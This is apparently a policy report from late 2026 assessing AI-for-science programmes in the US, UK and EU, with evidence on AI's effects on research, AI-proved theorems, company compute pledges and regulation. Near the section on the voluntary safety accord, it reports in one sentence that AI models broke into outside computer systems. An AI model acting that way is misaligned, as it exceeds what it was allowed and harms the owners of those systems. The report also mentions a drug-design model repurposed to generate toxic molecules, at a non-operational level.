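*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of the question. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and checked a sample of its decisions against human experts' judgements. The model identified about 311,000 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

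Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner. But AI papers had smaller teams, averaging two junior scientists instead of nearly three, so those who got a place on a team may have gained partly because others were left out.

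AI probably did not cause the whole difference in output between scientists who use it and those who don't. If it did, American science could beat the doubling goal, measured in papers, by getting everyone to use AI. Scientists with better data and more money may be quicker to adopt AI, and someone who writes many papers has more chances to use it in one of them. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

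They also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, drew samples of AI and non-AI papers, and measured how far the most distant paper in each sample lay from the centre. That distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that more researchers were working on the same problem without building on each other's results.

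The most likely reason is that researchers who use AI tend to work on topics with plentiful data. A topic's popularity and its priority for funders were almost unrelated to how much AI its researchers used.

This finding is weaker than the title's claim. AI papers can be more alike than other papers without science as a whole becoming narrower, because they make up only 1 per cent of all papers. The risk of narrowing is greater if governments move large sums towards AI, because researchers would then have a reason to leave questions that lack data. The study mostly covers older machine-learning methods and excludes mathematics and computer science, so it can't establish how the models of 2026 are affecting research.

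Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found almost the opposite effect on the range of topics. They studied AlphaFold, whose release in July 2021 suddenly gave biologists hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. They compared proteins whose structures were already known with proteins whose structures were not. Basic research on the second group rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the first, so scientists moved towards proteins they had previously neglected.

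The two studies are compatible if data attracts researchers. Most AI tools need data that already exists, but AlphaFold supplied predictions where experimental data was missing. This is an argument for programmes that pay for new datasets.

Hill and Stein also found that laboratories kept working out protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold, apparently because researchers use its predictions to help with experiments. They found no sign that companies had begun early drug development on the newly accessible proteins, though that may still happen. By 2026, AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI for science, had changed what biologists study but had not visibly changed which proteins drug developers pursue.

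One explanation is that steps other than structure prediction were holding up drug development. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth complains that funders and policymakers treat AI as a "magic accelerant", and quotes a comparison to widening a road when the delay is at the tollbooth. *AI in Science*, a theoretical paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, likewise predicts that gains will vary by field and stage of research. It predicts that AI will help more with design than with choosing questions, and that its effects will differ between biology, where data is rich, and physics, where unexplained observations are scarce. A single national productivity figure would hide these differences.

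### The study MIT disowned

For about six months, supporters of AI in research had evidence that looked much stronger. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large American company that had randomised the introduction of an AI tool for discovering materials among 1,018 scientists. Randomisation prevents the keenest or best-funded scientists from all ending up in the group with AI. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, leading to 39 per cent more patent filings and 17 per cent more product innovation.

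These results seemed to trace the benefit of AI from the laboratory to the market. According to Stanford's web page *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the *Economist* and the *Wall Street Journal* cited the paper, and two of the leading economists at MIT, where Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student, praised it.

On 16 May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* announced that an internal review had concluded the paper "should be withdrawn from public discourse". The university said it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research". The Decoder reported that MIT stepped in because the paper was shaping public debate although it had not passed peer review. Toner-Rodgers, who had left the university, had not asked for the paper's withdrawal as MIT instructed. According to The Atlantic, the online archive hosting the paper later removed it, citing concerns about the data and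 incomplete ethics-review requirements. MIT kept the review confidential, so outsiders don't know exactly what it found.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, had already cited the paper in a March 2025 report on generative AI and work, and the European Central Bank had cited it in an April 2025 publication, according to Stanford. These citations do not show that either institution relied heavily on the result, and neither runs an AI-for-science programme. The American, British and European programmes all began months after MIT's announcement, and there is no sign that they were based on the paper. The closest connection is Google DeepMind's 2024 essay, which originally cited the paper but was corrected, and which Kratsios later used.

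Neither the *Nature* study nor the AlphaFold study randomly assigned AI to scientists, so neither fills the gap left by the disowned paper. A government could produce randomised evidence by giving an AI tool to some of its own laboratories, chosen at random, before the others.

### What happened in mathematics

In July 2026, Kratsios wrote that AI systems had "begun to prove novel theorems", which understated their progress. In May, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian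 conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that people could check the counterexample very quickly but were highly unlikely to have found it by brute force.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, the Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

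The model's contribution in this release would appear almost twice as large if measured by the number of papers rather than the number of problems.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

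These results put it beyond doubt that AI can make major discoveries, but mathematics is the field where AI has the fewest obstacles. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover, and Lean can check a proof far faster than a clinical trial can test a drug. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can make major discoveries in any science whose main difficulty is reasoning, but much weaker evidence for sciences held back by a lack of observations. It also doesn't by itself support the second link in the argument, from discoveries to better health and growth, because nobody has yet shown what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis will do for either.

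All of the results above came from companies' general models, not from Genesis, the British strategy or RAISE. According to IFP, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed agreements with DOE, but mathematics is not among the purposes that IFP lists for the department's 26 challenges. The companies relied on earlier work by others, including the mathematicians who built Lean's library of checked proofs. But they paid for the breakthroughs in this field themselves, so the results support the claim that AI speeds up discovery without showing that the state needs to fund it.

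Mathematics also shows why higher productivity may not mean more scientists or more opportunity for them. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, almost all before OpenAI's October release. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. If many of them leave, output per mathematician will rise even if total output does not.

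### One year of the public programmes

So far, the Genesis Mission has mostly activity to show rather than scientific gains. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) relays a blog post in which Nvidia, one of the mission's partners, counts more than 5,000 proposals. The Department of Energy counts 297 projects in the first year, so fewer than 6 per cent of proposals were selected.

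Kratsios estimates that a young scientist spends two to four months drafting a federal grant proposal. If each Genesis proposal took only one month, the roughly 4,700 unsuccessful ones took nearly 400 years of working time. Some teams will reuse the ideas elsewhere, but a measure of productivity should count that time as well as the discoveries.

It is too early to judge the projects. The Department of Energy selected most of them only on 22 July 2026. Even if work had started that day, a nine-month project would end in late April 2027 and a three-year project in July 2029. The larger projects from October will run until late 2029 at the earliest. So will four robotics testbeds, for which the department set aside $30 million over three years. Papers will often appear after the funding ends, and products will take longer.

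The awards made in December 2025 have had more time to produce results, but they paid mostly for shared models, data and equipment. The platform DOE has unveiled is an engineering achievement, but it counts as progress towards the goal only if it helps scientists find things they would otherwise have found later or not at all.

DOE's first annual report, due on 24 November, should contain better evidence. But Trump required the department to send it only to him, through two White House offices, and did not require anyone to publish it.

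Britain and the EU have even fewer results to report. The British drug mission's deadline is 2030, and the first RAISE research grant was not due to be signed until mid-December 2026.

None of this means the programmes are failing. If Genesis were on course to double research productivity by steady growth, the gain after one year would be about 7 per cent. Nobody could reliably detect a change that small in the number of new drugs or in economic growth, which vary from year to year for many other reasons.

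DOE could use the 5,000 proposals to run a good test. Researchers could follow teams that narrowly won funding and teams that narrowly missed it, then compare what each group discovered. This would be cheaper than the controlled experiments that Kratsios wants science agencies to run on how they award money. It would show what the grants achieved, but to learn how much of that was due to AI, researchers would also need similar projects that didn't use it. The department's one-sentence announcement of its metascience initiative doesn't explain how the initiative will work.

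## Do these programmes fund narrow scientific tools or general-purpose AI?

These programmes fund both. Most of the research grants that governments have described in detail pay for data, laboratories and models for particular fields. The largest sums go to computing power, which can serve either purpose. In the United States, much of that computing power comes from companies that make general-purpose AI or the chips it runs on.

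Narrow scientific tools and general-purpose models carry different risks. A frontier model can write software and answer follow-up questions, including for people with no training in biology, whereas AlphaFold can do neither. AlphaFold's success is therefore a poor reason for the public to help fund general-purpose models or accept their risks.

Narrow tools can be dangerous too. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had changed a drug-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. But the researchers were specialists, and a poisoner would still have to make the molecules. Governments can limit this kind of misuse partly by controlling sensitive data, chemicals and laboratories. With a frontier model, they also have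 to find out how much a novice could learn from it.

### Four kinds of funded work

Some of the money pays for datasets and instruments, including the RNA database that a San Diego team is expanding and OpenBind in Britain. In October 2026 the NSF and DOE announced more than $100 million for scientific instruments and autonomous laboratories, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), a news agency's account of a White House summit. This work can support both narrow and general-purpose AI. A biologist can use a public RNA database to train a small specialised model, and a company can add the same database to the training data for a general-purpose one.

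Models for one field are the clearest cases of narrow scientific AI. At least five of the twelve larger projects the Department of Energy selected in October are of this type. One is the digital twin of a fusion machine. A University of Washington team will build tools for designing enzymes, and a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign will design molecules that help extract rare-earth elements. MIT will speed up calculations in particle physics, and Fermilab, a national laboratory, will design microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. The twelve projects share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each.

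A far larger project is also limited to one field. The National Institutes of Health, DOE and Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, are launching a $1.8 billion programme to build virtual models of cells. Biologists would use them to predict how a disease develops or how a cell responds to a drug. The sum is more than eleven times the combined value of the twelve October awards, though IANS does not report how much each partner will pay or over how many years.

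Scientific foundation models and agents that plan experiments are harder to classify. Argonne's $30 million consortium is building models for several fields. A team led by the University of California, Irvine will use several AI agents to map and manage deep underground reservoirs for geothermal energy in MAESTRO, one of the October projects. In Britain, ARIA chose twelve "AI scientist" projects in early 2026 and gave each about £500,000 for nine months' work.

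Developers often build an AI agent for scientific work by connecting a company's general-purpose model to scientific software and laboratory robots. Funding for the agent counts as science funding, but a frontier model may do its planning.

The remaining money buys access to companies' general-purpose models or the computing power behind them. That computing power can also support narrow scientific tools, since the same processors can train a model of crystals or run a chatbot. The Cambridge team behind MACE, for example, used public computing time on such a tool. In October the Trump administration announced a $1 billion computing and training programme involving universities, companies and the state of Georgia. The programme could support either type of AI.

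| Kind of work | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets and instruments | Instruments and autonomous laboratories (over $100 million) | OpenBind (£8 million) | Laboratory automation (€32 million) |
| Models for one field | Virtual cells ($1.8 billion, including private money) | MACE (computing time) | Materials science network (€15 million, also for data and robotics) |
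| Scientific foundation models and agents | Argonne consortium ($30 million) | ARIA's AI scientist projects (about £6 million) | Scientific foundation models (€30 million) |
| Company models and computing power | Company pledges ($2.4 billion, largely in kind) | Cloud computing for researchers (up to £250 million) | Time in AI gigafactories (up to €600 million) |

The bottom row has the largest sum in every column, but this partly reflects prices. A good dataset may need a few dozen skilled people, while a large computing centre needs thousands of chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The sums are therefore a poor guide to which kind of work officials value most.

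Research on AI itself does not fit any of the four groups. RAISE's second pillar and the two new British laboratories for fundamental AI research both fund it. In the call for the European grant, published on its research results website, CORDIS, the European Commission asks leading institutes to push "the frontier of the domain" and to contribute ideas for later "moonshot" projects. Such work might improve general-purpose AI without producing anything a chemist could use. AlphaFold is not a reason to fund it, but Europeans may have good reasons to do so, including independence from American companies.

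### What the companies pledged to Genesis

The Genesis Mission Consortium, which started in February 2026, brings companies and public researchers together in working groups. On 8 October the White House announced that eleven companies would support it with resources worth $2.4 billion. (Officials have also used the figure of $2.5 billion for company support.)

| Company | Pledge | Share of total |
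|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 6% |
| Google | $150 million | 6% |
| Six others, including Amazon Web Services and Micron | About $400 million | 17% |

Nvidia and AMD, which mainly sell chips, account for more than three-fifths of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the best-known frontier models, account for about a fifth. Chatbot access is therefore a smaller part of the consortium's contribution than the list of names suggests, and scientists could use much of the computing power to train their own models. Credits from OpenAI or Anthropic are different, because those companies mainly sell access to general-purpose models.

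Little of this appears to be cash. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the whole sum as AI tools and credits that scientists can spend on a company's services. The clearest exception may be part of Nvidia's $1 billion pledge. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the pledge over that period to support university research, fund quantum computing and back cloud providers that serve the government. Some of that could be cash, but Nvidia has not said how it will divide the sum, and it set the $1 billion value itself.

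A computing credit usually costs a company less than its face value. If a company charges $10 for an hour of computing that costs it $4 to provide, a pledge of $150 million in credits would cost it $60 million, or less if scientists did not use them all. But if its machines were already full, each hour it gave to a scientist would be an hour it could not sell, and the pledge would cost it nearly the full $150 million.

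In the second case, the company would have a reason to make scientists wait. Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*, points out that "credits are not capacity" and that nobody has explained how the companies will reserve computing time for researchers. A team that could use its credits only when demand was low could still analyse old data, but it could not rely on them to steer an experiment in progress.

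The pledges are also temporary, whereas a dataset or a robot laboratory can remain useful for decades. A laboratory that builds its methods around one company's model will have to pay for that model or rebuild its work when the credits run out. DOE could reduce this problem by requiring teams to keep their data and software compatible with other models, which would also make the results easier to check after a company withdrew an old model.

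The pledges may still give a university group a large training run it could never otherwise afford, and the companies' engineers may help it avoid expensive mistakes. But $2.4 billion in credits is not comparable with $2.4 billion in grants, which can also pay for a doctoral student, a microscope or a year of fieldwork.

### Britain's agreements with three companies

In 2025 the UK government signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These state what the parties hope to do and are not legally binding. None includes a fund of credits like the American one, and science is central to only one of them.

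Anthropic signed an agreement with the UK government in February 2025, mainly to explore how Claude could improve public services. Ministers said the partnership would also help produce scientific breakthroughs. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help build an assistant for its website, GOV.UK, starting with advice for people looking for work. OpenAI's agreement, from July 2025, also covers the use of AI in public services and investment in data centres.

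Google DeepMind's December 2025 agreement gives British scientists priority access to four of its "AI for science" systems, two of them narrow scientific tools and two that rely on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The narrow tools are AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini writes many versions of a computer program, a separate program scores them, and Gemini then tries to improve the best ones. The AI co-scientist uses several Gemini-based agents to propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses.

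The company also promised to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, where Gemini would help direct its robots. A scientist there might use a narrow model to predict a crystal's properties and a general-purpose one to decide which crystal to make next.

All three companies agreed to work with AISI on safety. Anthropic and the government said they would build on Anthropic's existing collaboration with the institute. OpenAI agreed to share technical information to help the institute understand what OpenAI's models can do and what security risks they pose. Google DeepMind gave the most detail, planning joint research on monitoring models' written reasoning, on models that follow instructions but harm their users' wellbeing, and on AI's economic effects.

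This is more than ministers offered in the AI for Science Strategy, which does not mention AISI. Cooperation is still voluntary, because the agreements give the institute no power to demand a model or delay its release, and a company could leave without penalty. But the agreements show that a government can ask the same company for scientific tools and safety research at the same time.

### From "artificial" to "super"

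At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Trump announced a new name for all of these systems, complaining that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake and it is not fake". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he had already asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose a replacement. "Superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls, and "super intelligence" received 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes in another.

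A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and the White House unveiled an accord with AI companies the same day (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six technology executives' signatures appear beside Trump's on a page that he posted online (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Four of the six work for Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which made their pledges to Genesis nine days later.

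The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. For now, SI has the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. The definition does not require the system to be very capable, let alone more capable than a person.

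The word "superintelligence" is confusing here because researchers already use it for a machine that would outthink the best human minds in nearly every field, and some fear that people could not control one. In its account of the October summit, IANS wrote that Genesis would use "superintelligence" to speed up discovery. A reader who knew only the researchers' meaning would conclude that the United States had already built such a machine and given it to its national laboratories.

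Agencies have also had trouble with the change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was still updating its wording. The Department of Energy wrote "SI" when it described its October projects but left "AI" in several of their titles. One team, for example, will secure an "AI advantage" by training "SI models". The web page for the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order has a menu link to "Lead the World in AI".

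Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that companies will have to keep track of both terms, because state laws, contracts and their own policies still use the old one. For scientists, the problem is mostly a nuisance. Someone who searches federal websites for AI grants may miss the newest ones, and anyone who compares spending before and after September 2026 will have to search for both terms.

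Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI and recommend whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The definition could matter more than the change of name. Wiley Rein expects the proposal to affect the laws that authorise standards work at NIST and AI research at the NSF and DOE, though only Congress can change those laws. A definition limited to the most capable systems could exclude a model of enzymes from a programme for SI research, while one as broad as the present definition of AI would keep every tool eligible but make the name less informative.

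Even before the order, "artificial intelligence" covered systems as different as weather models and frontier models, which is one reason AlphaFold could appear in arguments about both kinds of system. The new name still covers both, but it is also boastful. Calling the RNA project's models "super" gives a modest scientific tool some of the glamour of frontier AI, but it could equally make people afraid of the tool. Jason Blazakis argues in a Talking Points Memo opinion article, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), that the name brings to mind both a utopia and the end of humanity.

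The term also links science to other policies. On the government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House calls Genesis its "SI-for-Science initiative" and lists it beside orders to speed up permits for data centres and to export American AI. A reader could easily mistake the whole list for a science programme. Scientists need data centres too, but most data centres serve commercial customers.

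### Is the distinction disappearing?

People who favour general-purpose AI for science can point to mathematics, where companies' general-purpose models produced the breakthroughs of 2026. Much of the work in other sciences also consists of reading papers, writing software, checking calculations and deciding what to try next. General-purpose models can do this work, most of which narrow models can't, and they can also operate the narrow models. An agent could use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, simulate how a drug attaches to it and then write instructions for a laboratory robot.

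If research develops in this way, a government that paid only for narrow tools would leave its busy scientists to coordinate them without a general-purpose model. On this view, credits for Claude or GPT are as much a part of science funding as microscopes are, even though the companies also sell the same models to banks.

This argument is strong for work that people can do with text and code, but weaker for work that relies on streams of measurements. A weather service, for example, must turn millions of satellite and balloon readings into an accurate forecast quickly and at low cost, and a specialised system remains the natural choice for that. A general-purpose model might explain the forecast or help engineers improve the specialised system, but that does not mean it could replace that system. DOE's October awards suggest that the department expects to need both types for some time.

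The opposing view is that systems companies built for other purposes gain a good reputation from their association with science. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would train frontier models even if no scientist used them, because businesses and the public pay for them. By contrast, the enlarged RNA database would probably not exist without public money. When politicians present both as investments in cures and clean energy, voters may credit the frontier models with benefits that came from the data, and may overlook what else those models can do.

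The way officials talk provides some evidence for this worry. They use one name for a fusion simulator, a chatbot and a data centre permit, which makes it harder to ask which of them produced a discovery. The companies also gain from the association. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described its pledge as putting "advanced Super Intelligence in the hands of America's scientists", although part of the money will go to cloud providers that serve the government. But neither the name nor the publicity shows that anybody meant to mislead. Companies normally advertise what they give away, and some of their gifts will help.

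The two views conflict less than they seem to. General-purpose models can be excellent scientific tools even though companies built them mainly for other customers. Their usefulness to scientists is a good reason for a government to buy scientists access, but it is not enough to justify subsidising development that private investors already pay for. It also does not make the models safer, since a model that can plan a difficult experiment for a chemist may be able to plan one for someone who intends harm.

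The distinction therefore remains useful even when a research project uses both types of system. A funder can record which system did which part of the work, as scientists already record which microscope they used. DOE could start with the pledged credits by publishing how much of the computing time goes to training scientists' own models and how much to running the companies' models.

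## Was science used as a reason for light regulation?

Governments mostly did not use science as a reason for light regulation. In 2025 and 2026 the American and British governments promised discoveries from AI while resisting binding duties on the companies that develop it, but they usually justified this by citing growth, investment or beating China. The EU promoted AI for science while also regulating developers.

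The last link in the four-link argument is the claim that expected discoveries justify fewer rules. A minister makes this claim if she says that a testing law would delay cancer drugs. She does not make it if she praises cancer research in one chapter and attacks red tape in another without connecting them, or if her reason for wanting fewer rules is to attract investors. Sorting the main documents this way shows what officials argued in public, but not what they thought privately or what their readers concluded.

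### The first order and the Paris speech

In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. He then signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), telling his advisers to find and undo anything agencies had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American "dominance". He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

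Trump listed the purposes of that dominance as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Flourishing could include new medicines, but he did not mention any. Nor did he argue that AI would improve research, which is the AI-for-science argument. He mentioned research only as a source of AI, when he credited America's lead partly to its "world-class research institutions".

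Vice President JD Vance came closer to the fourth link at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. The R Street Institute, a sympathetic think tank, reports in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that he promised "countless revolutionary applications", listing economic innovation, job creation and national security first, then health care. He then warned that the promise of AI "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators", according to AP News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

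Vance's argument has the same form as the fourth link, since he says rules would deprive the world of a benefit. But the benefit he had in mind was a new industrial revolution, and the harm he warned of was to an industry. CIO Dive quotes him as saying that too many rules could kill it "just as it's taking off". Someone who cares about medical research could find support for light regulation in the speech, because health care is on the list, but they would have to add the missing step by naming a rule and the research it would delay.

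### What the Action Plan does with science

The White House published the plan Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July. In its introduction, three of his advisers, including Kratsios, promise that AI will help Americans discover new materials, make new drugs and find new ways to harness energy. Two paragraphs later they call for the country to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". No other official American document on AI policy puts the promise of scientific discovery and the call for deregulation so close together.

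Science was used as a reason for light regulation, but only indirectly. The advisers write that winning the AI race will bring a golden age, which includes the discoveries, and that winning requires fewer rules. Their case for deregulation rests mainly on the race. It would stand without the promised materials and drugs, because the advisers also expect the winner to set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* similarly describes victory over China as the administration's top priority and freedom to innovate as the key to winning.

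The chapter on deregulation opens with the need "to maintain global leadership in AI" and does not mention science. The advisers propose asking businesses which federal rules hinder them, reviewing those rules, and reopening Federal Trade Commission cases that might "unduly burden AI innovation". They also want agencies to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI-related money.

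In the chapter on AI-enabled science, the advisers blame slow research on a shortage of experiments, not on regulation. AI can propose materials and protein structures faster than laboratories can test them, so the advisers recommend automated laboratories, new kinds of research organisation and better datasets. They even propose requiring scientists to disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in federally funded research.

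Medicine is a partial exception. In a chapter on adoption, the advisers say that health care has been slow to take up AI, partly because of distrust, "a complex regulatory landscape" and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. They propose letting companies test tools under the supervision of regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. This would affect hospitals more than laboratories, and clearer standards might mean more rules.

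AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a policy database's copy of the text, calls for a new binding rule on scientists in its biosecurity chapter. The advisers predict "nearly limitless potential in biology", including cures for new diseases, but warn that AI could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Under their proposed rule, any institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on the institutions' word.

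The advisers are also more open about the limits of frontier models than the rest of the plan might suggest. They admit that the models' inner workings "are poorly understood", and that even experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They recommend a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems and making them harder to trick. CAISI would test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

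None of this would oblige a developer to do anything, because CAISI would test models "in partnership" with the companies. The advisers say they want more interpretability research because the armed forces cannot safely use a system they cannot predict. Still, they took the dangers seriously enough to spend public money on addressing them, in the same document in which they attack red tape and promise new drugs.

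### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, seventeen days after launching the Genesis Mission, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He had just told the public that AI would transform American science, so the order was a clear opportunity to use that promise as an argument against regulation.

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for light regulation on the basis of the AI race, not science. "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", it says. The word "science" appears in the order only in Kratsios's job title. The order objects that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, that some states force "ideological bias" into models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders.

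The order set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose part of their remaining federal broadband money. Trump also asked Kratsios and David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

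Another clause of the order, which could affect research more directly, requires agencies to consider making their discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing, or not enforcing, AI laws that Trump opposes. If an agency applied this to scientific programmes, it would be using research money to press states for light regulation, whether or not anyone gave research as the reason. But the order does not single out research grants, and a grant to a university may not count as a grant to its state.

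### An accord instead of a law

Trump's main answer to calls for safety rules came on 29 September 2026, when he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of checks on frontier models:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
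2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The list is sensible, and the outside checks could find failures that a company would rather not look for. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves.

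The signatories did not cite scientific discoveries to justify this arrangement. A passage quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) bases it on each company's own duty to make its technology safe and earn the trust of customers and the public. The immediate reason for the accord was a series of incidents in which models broke into outside computer systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it Washington's response to "the most alarming run" of safety failures so far.

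The signatories left open the possibility of turning these promises into "laws or regulations" later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both men could support the text because it leaves the consequences of breaking a promise to be decided later.

Members of Congress have been working on stronger measures. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley adds in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) that the draft would write existing federal programmes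 into law.

By late July the House also had the FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026) describes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Senate negotiators went further in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and let the government block unsafe models. The draft, too, would override state laws.

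Congress had not passed any of these by early December 2026, but the Senate draft is evidence against the idea that promises of discovery have made binding rules politically impossible in Washington. Senators were negotiating a power to block models ten months after the launch of Genesis and almost two years into an administration that had opposed binding rules from its first week.

### Britain's missing bill

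The UK government planned to regulate frontier models by law before it had a strategy for AI in science. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, ministers promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. In their January 2025 response to Clifford's action plan, they again promised to consult, but they later postponed the bill.

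The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. These reasons concerned diplomacy and investment. Later that year ministers talked of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which gave them another reason for delay because artists and AI companies disagreed bitterly about copyright.

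Clifford had already advised caution about regulation on economic grounds. He called Britain's light approach a "source of strength" compared with more heavily regulated countries. He wanted regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation and growth, and suggested that ministers consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" if regulators did too little. But he also recommended giving regulators more money to hire AI experts and continuing to support AISI. He thought badly designed rules could hold back adoption, particularly in medicine, and good ones could speed it up by giving users confidence.

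The two arguments again nearly overlap in medicine. A hospital may hesitate to buy an AI tool because nobody knows which standard applies, so a regulator could help patients sooner by writing one. In October 2025, Liz Kendall drew on the same concern when she proposed an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could test products under temporarily relaxed rules, though she presented it mainly as a way to help the economy.

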